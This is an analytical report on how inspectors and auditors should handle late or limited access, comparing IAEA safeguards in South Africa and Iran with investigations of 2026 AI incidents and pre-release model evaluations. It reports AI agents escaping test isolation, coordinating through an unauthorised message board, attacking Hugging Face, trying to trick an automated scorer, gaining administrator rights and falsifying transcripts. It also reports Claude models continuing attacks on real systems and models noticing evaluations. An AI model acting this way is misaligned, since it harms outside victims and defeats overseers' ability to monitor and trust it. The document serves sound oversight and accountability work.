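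Access to people and places made up for much of the imprecision. The IAEA could visit other industrial and scientific organisations when it thought this necessary, and Kelley reports that South Africa granted every such request. Inspectors once unexpectedly found particles of highly enriched uranium at a site for test explosions. They traced the particles to a workshop that had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium, where one had contaminated the other. If a country had refused such follow-up visits, the same finding could have raised suspicion for years.

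South Africa also benefited from goodwill. It was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under ordinary inspection, whereas when Libya gave up its programme in 2003, the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride. South Africa was becoming a democracy and had volunteered its secrets, so most governments were less suspicious from the start and needed less evidence to reach the same confidence.

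### Iran since June 2025

In Iran the most important evidence may be intact, but inspectors can't reach it. They stopped work when Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025, and the IAEA had decided to withdraw them all by the end of the month. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the other 8 kg is based on Iran's own information and on estimates from the plants' operating records.

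This uranium would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's standard if Iran enriched it further. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, calculates that it could fit into as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. The IAEA normally aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check this uranium for 17 months.

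Iran has refused some inspections and allowed others. In November 2025 Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel launched a new war on 28 February 2026. Since then Iran has let inspectors into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and again in the autumn.

From outside, the IAEA can only look for movement and can't confirm what is inside a tunnel. In February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. A diplomat quoted in AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026) said the agency saw no further movement at key sites after the new war began. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security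 Council* that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium is still at one site.

### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran gives several reasons for not allowing normal inspections. It argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In a letter of 3 November it cited the American president's public threats to attack Iran's nuclear facilities again. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's November report, describes the letter.

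Some of Iran's objections concern what inspectors might reveal. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that an inspection's real purpose was probably to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran also said the United States' offer of $20 million for information on its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that the IAEA would work to protect confidential information. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

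France, Germany, Britain and the United States reply that the agreement cannot be suspended. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), adds that the IAEA sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. Their legal argument is strong. But the safety argument addresses the risk to inspectors, while Iran says it fears that somebody will bomb whatever the inspectors locate.

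That fear affects how strongly a refusal suggests diversion. Suppose a state that had diverted uranium would refuse access 95% of the time, while an innocent state would refuse 10% of the time in peacetime and 80% of the time under threat of attack. If the probability of diversion was 20% before the refusal, it would rise to 70% in peacetime but only to 23% under threat of attack. These figures are invented, and people will disagree about the 80%, but refusal during a war is clearly weaker evidence of diversion than refusal in peacetime, even if it breaches the agreement just as much.

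Inspectors can learn more by making an offer that meets the stated objection. The IAEA still doesn't know the exact location of the declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. In February 2026 it offered to examine the plant's design somewhere else, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. An innocent state worried about revealing a location has less reason to refuse such an offer. The new war began ten days later, so Iran's failure to accept the offer is hard to interpret.

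Delay may also make an honest account harder to verify. Rauf notes that the strikes could have dispersed some of the uranium or mixed it with rubble, and that inspectors might have to sift through concrete, steel and unexploded weapons. They have a count of the tagged cylinders from just before the attacks, but if they eventually find 400 kg, the missing 41 kg could be in the debris, in a hidden workshop or partly in both. Governments would then be tempted, as in 2003, to treat a gap in the accounts as proof of a stockpile.

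A diplomatic agreement to dilute the uranium could create a similar difficulty. According to Tabnak, a memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed in June 2026 provided for settling the fate of the uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. On 8 July, President Trump declared the memorandum over. If the two countries revive the idea, inspectors should measure each cylinder before anyone dilutes its contents, because dilution would otherwise destroy the evidence of how much highly enriched uranium Iran still had.

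### "Not verified" and "violated"

In its November 2026 report, the IAEA wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of the material Iran had declared (quoted in The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The agency used the double negative deliberately, because it can't confirm what happened to uranium it can't locate but has not found that Iran took any of it for weapons.

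However, the agency's board has found that Iran violated other duties. In June 2025, the day before the attacks, the board declared Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the board recalled that finding and separately said that the agency can't verify that there has been no diversion. It also regretted that Iran has not provided the information and access needed to check its declared uranium.

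The board reported Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The four sponsors said that the board had put off this mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Murphy points out that the finding behind the referral predates the dispute over the bombed sites. Without that context, readers could easily misread the referral as meaning that inspectors had caught Iran diverting the 440.9 kg.

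*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* notes that "non-compliance" has no agreed definition and doesn't appear in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the safeguards agreements. The word can cover a late report, a refusal to admit inspectors and a secret bomb programme, which makes them easier to confuse. An access agreement for AI audits should define separate terms for breaking a substantive rule, failing to provide access, and leaving a claim unverified.

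The standard safeguards agreement handles part of this problem well by allowing the board to report a state to the Security Council if the agency can't verify that there has been no diversion, even without proof that diversion took place. Without this rule, a state could avoid consequences by keeping inspectors out until the evidence was gone.

### How to state a finding after late access

These rules apply to any inspection that started late, including an audit of an AI company:

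1. Report separately on whether the party gave the access it owed, whether inspectors could verify its claim, and whether they found a violation. A party can fail to give access without having broken the underlying rule.
2. Give the date of the last reliable check, and distinguish what inspectors measured from what they estimated. The 432.9 kg and the 440.9 kg in Iran are close, but only one is a verified amount.
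3. State the chance that the inspection would have found a violation if there had been one, given the delay. If nobody can estimate it, say so, and don't present the clean result as reassurance.
4. Describe missing items as missing. Give the possible error in the accounts and list the ways the items could have disappeared, including bad bookkeeping and unrecorded destruction.
5. Record the party's reasons for any delay or cleanup, what inspectors did to test them, and whether it accepted an alternative that met its objections.
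6. Keep the strength of the evidence separate from any prior suspicion. Readers who trust the party more or less than the inspectors do can then draw their own conclusions.
7. Say what could still change the finding, such as a backup, a witness or a visit to another site, and how long that evidence is likely to last.

An auditor who received an AI company's logs late might write: "The company owed us these logs on 1 March and supplied them on 22 March. By then it had deleted the logs from before 10 February. We found no prohibited training run in the remaining logs, but they cover only about half the period in question, so we cannot tell whether one took place. The company says the deletion was automatic, and its settings from January support this. Its cloud provider's billing records could supply some of the missing information, but the provider will delete them on 30 June."

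The access agreement should specify in advance what happens after a finding like this. For example, the company might have to pay for further checks or keep its records for longer. If only a proven violation had consequences, a company with something to hide would be better off losing the logs than handing them over.

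## Investigating an AI incident after the event

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI then let two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how they got their evidence.

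### From two days to six

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent sets up the main message board | −5 |
| 13 July | The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face takes place | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in and says it suspects an AI agent | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the message board | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges that the attack came from its own tests | 8 |
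| 29 July | OpenAI and the investigators agree terms. The first visit begins that evening and ends on 31 July | 16 |
| 5–6 August | Second visit | 23 |
| 15–16 August | Third visit | 33 |
| 26 August | The investigators and OpenAI publish separate reports | 44 |

A letter from the Office of Representative Casar in the US Congress gives the dates of the two July announcements. OpenAI could expect questions once Hugging Face had gone public, so the interim lasted at least 13 days. It may have begun earlier, because The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board.

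The board was the investigators' most important record, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By the day before, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that held it, so they could have deleted or edited messages. The investigators saw that agents had tried this earlier and failed. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much, but couldn't rule it out. Arms inspectors mainly have to worry about tampering by the government under inspection, but after an AI incident, the agents may have tampered with the evidence even if the company was honest.

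The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because their drafts described gaps in the data.

### How the findings changed as data arrived

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full board of 1.2 million entries. The full board arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

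OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This was a quick way to find agents involved in the attack, but it could easily miss agents whose earlier work had led up to it.

On 3 August the investigators offered OpenAI a choice. It could provide a much broader set of data, or they could go ahead with what they had and state clearly that it might be incomplete. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the broader set would take substantially longer to assemble.

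During the second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, 15 of which concerned the Hugging Face attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found the agents for only three messages. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found them for six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

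For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300.

| Stage | Evidence | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| After the first visit | About 285 transcripts, and a full message board they had barely had time to read | No confident conclusions |
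| After the second visit | The same transcripts, with approximate times added and some messages traced to their authors | What kinds of message agents sent and how they reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| After the third visit | About 1,300 transcripts | How many agents took part, how their joint projects developed, and that agents had altered some records |

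With the extra data, the investigators also corrected their misreading of "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages. They first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that coordinated much of the work. While active, this agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board.

The published report also changed the public account of why the attack happened. In July, news reports said that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. The investigators concluded that most were trying to find out how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had already decided that their exercises were impossible. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed their motive for tricking the scorer.

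### Why the investigators trusted the final data

During the third visit, the investigators repeated their test with another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. For six more, they could identify the agent but not the action, often because the agent's transcript ended early or had a gap. They could not trace the last message at all.

They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The sample supports this. If the transcripts had covered the authors of only 95% of messages, the chance of failing to trace at most one in 100 would have been about 4%:

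0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.04

The test works because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. If OpenAI had left out an agent's transcript, that agent's messages would still have been on the board, with no identifiable author. This is how the investigators discovered in August that they had less than a third of the relevant activity. To defeat the test, a company would have to remove matching material from both records.

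The test can't detect activity that left no trace on the board, and agents also communicated elsewhere, including through an outside file-sharing service. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the software system that hosted it. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Their own searches of the transcripts suggested that agents had sent few relevant messages by other routes.

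Agents had also altered some of the records. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though all the false entries the investigators found were small and obvious.

Another weakness was that the transcripts didn't show when each agent took each action, only roughly when it started and stopped. OpenAI said it couldn't recover those times quickly enough, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was 12 seconds, but some estimates could be off by hours where an agent rarely saw the time. Recording the time of every action from the start would have avoided this work.

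### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator rights over the message board's host system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation did not cover either.

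The terms also limited the investigators to seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed. The investigators found that it had, because agents looked for ways to cheat when an exercise was impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

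The terms excluded questions about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's plans to prevent another one. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but couldn't tell the public whether a similar attack was likely.

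About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model after the attack and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the investigators from replaying any part of the incident. They also had no direct access to the company's systems. They could ask for particular data, and OpenAI decided what to provide.

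Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, in six days. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One, for example, did not make clear that an attacking agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

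The investigators checked what they could by hand, but admitted that they might not have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had deliberately misled them. In a future investigation, another developer's model could analyse a sample of the same transcripts. The company would have to agree to let a competitor's system read them, or the investigators would need a model they could run on the premises.

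Finally, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. Readers can't check this statement, but it is still useful because the investigators could have refused to make it.

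### Who set the terms

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let them question nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment beyond the free computing. The investigators acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

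Critics objected that OpenAI had set the limits of an inquiry into its own conduct. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing the *New York Times*, said that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. The claim about the data is close to accurate. The agreed period covered 18 days, but virtually all the transcripts came from the last seven.

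Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and could work with outside experts such as METR. Congress already has some of that power. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web.

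These judgments are largely compatible. METR mostly praises the quality of the evidence within the agreed limits, and the tracing test supports that praise. The critics object to the limits themselves, and later news strengthened their case. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which the company had chosen not to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The investigators' terms did not allow them to look into unrelated targets, so the absence of other attacks from their findings did not show that there were none.

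At its most important point, the investigation also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. When the tracing test showed that most of the relevant activity was missing, OpenAI could have declined a third visit, and the investigators would have had to publish an account of the attack based on less than a third of the evidence.

### When the victim hears late

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it five days before OpenAI acknowledged its role. Other victims have had to wait for someone to tell them. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026, and the government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later.

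A delay like this affects evidence that the AI company doesn't hold. The victim's own logs may be the only independent record of what an agent opened or copied, but the victim has no reason to save them until it knows something happened. An organisation that deletes logs after 30 days would have lost those from 18 June by 18 July. One that keeps them for 90 days would have had six days left to save them.

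Victims of an AI incident may not detect it themselves. On 30 July, in its first disclosure of its own incidents, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic said it had reached two of them by then, and neither had detected the activity.

A company usually needs weeks to work out why an agent did something, but it doesn't need that explanation to warn the victim. It could tell the victim which dates, accounts and internet addresses to look for as soon as it has them. An access agreement should set separate deadlines for the warning and the explanation.

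### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic found its three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, before METR had examined anything, staff gathering transcripts for its outside investigation found a set that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September, at least seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incidents as severe.

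Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. To test this, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing, and that the company had relied too heavily on the model's own statements.

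The investigators at OpenAI could not run this test on the research model. They based their account of its motives largely on its written reasoning, the same kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. Their conclusion that the agents wanted to learn about the scorer is better supported than Anthropic's first explanation, because hundreds of agents acted on that aim as well as writing about it. They had weaker evidence that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, since that finding rests mainly on how seldom the agents mentioned doing so.

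Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's was. It covers all four incidents and includes transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The inquiry was to run for eight weeks at first and can continue if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

The eight weeks following the announcement ended on 4 November. As of 23 November, METR's publications list included no report on the incidents, so it is too early to judge whether the broader terms led to better findings.

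Since September, METR has published other work on Anthropic that readers could mistake for the result of the incident inquiry. One example is a report published on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation, on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work was separate from the inquiry. Another example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

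### What METR says investigators need

On 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents of this kind. It wants independent researchers to lead the investigations, or at least to review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access they would need. The table compares that access with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

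| What METR asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
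| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| For a deeper inquiry, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes | Outside the agreed questions |

With this access, investigators would try to learn whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was the narrower kind, and METR had not published a fuller follow-up by 23 November.

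Investigators can work in two stages, provided that the company keeps the evidence they will need for the second. They should interview staff early, before memories fade, but they can test a saved model or search training data months later. OpenAI says it encrypted its research model, so investigators could still replay parts of the attack if the company let them use the model and had also kept the software and settings the agents ran with.

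## Giving evaluators access before release

Outside evaluators usually test a new AI model in the last weeks before its release. The developer gives them an account on its systems, and they look for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur break into computers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), these tests help validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. Evaluators who find a danger at this stage can still influence the release, unlike investigators who arrive after an incident. But there must be enough time before the release for them to find the danger and for the company to act on it.

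### How long evaluators get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often get much less.

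The dates in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled from developers' system cards (the safety documents published with a model) and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the original research for the list, and miclchen checked only some of the entries. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, and SecureBio is a non-profit concerned with biological threats.

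| Model and release | Evaluator | Testing window | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took place in one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint on 10 July, preliminary results on 1 August | 17 to the results, 20 to release |
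| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 22 September | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | First checkpoint on 4 November, preliminary results on 14 November | 9 to the results |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
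| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, from 2 to 9 April, with two checkpoints | 6 |

*The last column counts weekdays, taking a week as five.*

Only GPT-5 reached 20 working days of pre-release access, and only if the count runs up to the day of release. METR's evaluation took three weeks of that time. Evaluators don't always test continuously while they have access. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, including at least two to three days of trying to make the model misbehave.

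The two most recent windows are among the shortest, but this doesn't show that companies are becoming less willing to give evaluators time. SecureBio's biology tests on GPT-5.5 may take less time than METR's broader evaluation of GPT-5. The list also leaves out evaluations whose length nobody disclosed, and it ends in April 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's other flagship models.

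### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

An evaluator with no access before release can test only the product that customers get. Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits may keep the evaluator from running enough tests for a reliable result. By the time testing starts, other people may already be misusing the model.

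Google faced a dispute over pre-release access in 2025. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an experimental model on 25 March and published a first safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking safety promises it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Critics also questioned whether the UK AI Security Institute had received the model before release or only afterwards. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, but it did not say when they had done so.

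Google first released the model as "experimental" and didn't make it generally available until June, so a test in April would have fallen between the two releases. The earlier date matters more for safety, because a malicious user can do as much with an experimental model as with a finished one. Access terms could define release as the first day anyone outside the company and its evaluators can use the model.

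### What evaluators can't do in a week

Evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can run public benchmarks and try simple prompts, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. They also struggle with *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model may fail a hacking exercise because it lacks the skill, or because the evaluators gave it poor instructions and the wrong tools. Ruling out the second explanation can take weeks.

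Repeat runs matter because a model may fail a task several times and then succeed. If an evaluator has time for only ten attempts and all of them fail, the model could still have a success rate of 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 100 straight failures, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 3%.

Evaluators can partly make up for a short testing period with deeper access. If the developer shows them the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for one to appear. That access also makes it easier to work out secret details of the model's design, so companies have been reluctant to give it.

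Evaluators who get access shortly before release may not have time to develop a new test if they need one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before release. According to the system card, the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act otherwise. Apollo expected that experiments to get around this would take significant time, and declined to give a formal assessment, which was more useful to readers than a clean result from tests it didn't trust.

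The developer also needs time to respond to what evaluators find. METR had preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release, and the UK institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 ended about four days before release. A developer could adjust a filter in that time, but would struggle to retrain the model and have evaluators test it again. Access terms should therefore set a date for the evaluators' results as well as for their access. In a window of 20 working days, for example, evaluators could report by day 14, leaving six days for fixes and a second test.

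Longer access windows take up developers' staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce this burden by following a common standard, so that they don't have to negotiate new terms for every model, and by appointing one person to coordinate the work.

### Why the released model may differ from the tested one

Developers often give evaluators more time by letting them start with a checkpoint from before training has finished. For example, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), in a survey of AI companies' safety practices, that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates.

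Further training can change the results in either direction. It may make the model more capable, so that it passes a test for dangerous capabilities that it failed in July. It may also teach the model to refuse more requests, so the early checkpoint would seem more dangerous than the released version. A longer window makes this problem worse because it gives the developer more time to change the model after the evaluators start. Charnock and colleagues warn that over 20 business days, the tested version may become too different from the one the company releases.

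Evaluators could do most of their work on an early checkpoint and then repeat some tests on the final candidate. The developer would give them a list of its changes so they could choose the tests most likely to be affected. If it also filed fingerprints of both versions, the evaluators could identify exactly which files their results apply to. They would still need a way to confirm that customers receive the version they tested last.

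### Models in use before release

Even a long window before release can come too late, because companies use models internally first. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI could have given evaluators 20 working days before every public launch without showing them that model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes the general point that the risks depend on how developers use and govern models inside the company.

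METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment designed to be repeated periodically, regardless of companies' release schedules. METR examined each participating company as a whole. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, which then approved what METR could disclose in the public version.

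Like routine inspections, periodic assessments can miss what happens between visits. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company that can't host evaluators continuously could agree to notify them before it gives a new model serious internal work, such as writing code that runs without review. The testing window would begin then, and a shorter check could follow before release.

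### Examining the training run

Evaluators may also be unable to tell from a finished model how it came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine the later stages of training, including saved checkpoints and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo is mainly concerned with *scheming*, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them.

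Evaluators can catch a scheming model if it misbehaves while they are watching, or if they understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do unwatched. Both methods can fail if the model is careful not to misbehave while watched and its reasoning is opaque. Earlier in training, the same model may have been less careful or reasoned more openly, so a checkpoint from that period could contain evidence that the final model does not. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but considers it likely.

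| What evaluators would examine | What they could learn | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from during training | Whether a worrying tendency appeared and later dropped out of sight | Competitors could train their own models on the reasoning if enough of it leaked |
| Training data, exercises and the model's attempts at them | Whether training rewarded the tendency | Evaluators learn valuable methods that they can't forget |
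| The developer's record of its decisions | How staff responded when they saw warning signs | Less, since the developer could redact the record |

The record of decisions matters because developers correct problems as they go. Suppose staff notice alarming statements in a model's reasoning and train it on examples of more pleasant reasoning. One such correction may be harmless, but dozens may teach the model to write reassuring things without changing what it does. An evaluator who saw only the final model could miss the original problem, much as an inspector could miss evidence in a repainted workshop, even if nobody had meant to hide anything.

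Apollo suggests starting with arrangements that reveal little about the developer's secrets. A developer could run the evaluators' tests on its own checkpoints and send back the results. It could also share only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behaved very differently, or let evaluators practise on an old run whose secrets have lost much of their value. All of these options require the developer to have kept the checkpoints. A developer that saves only every hundredth checkpoint should keep closely spaced ones around any sudden change in behaviour.

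Apollo also argues that these assessments need not delay a release, because evaluators can work while training continues. That is true of most of the work, but if evaluators find a serious problem near the end, the company still has to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model with a known problem. Apollo thinks early assessments probably shouldn't be tied to release dates. In that case, they would mainly help with later models.

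The method is unproven. Apollo acknowledges that nobody has seen a scheming model emerge outside an experiment, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with complete access. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in their adoption. Its first proposed step, running outside tests on intermediate checkpoints, would be a low-effort way to find out whether such tests reveal anything new.

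### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its terms first, on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction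 without revealing what it covers.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. A company's most valuable secrets may also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, the ban on seeing the architecture could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

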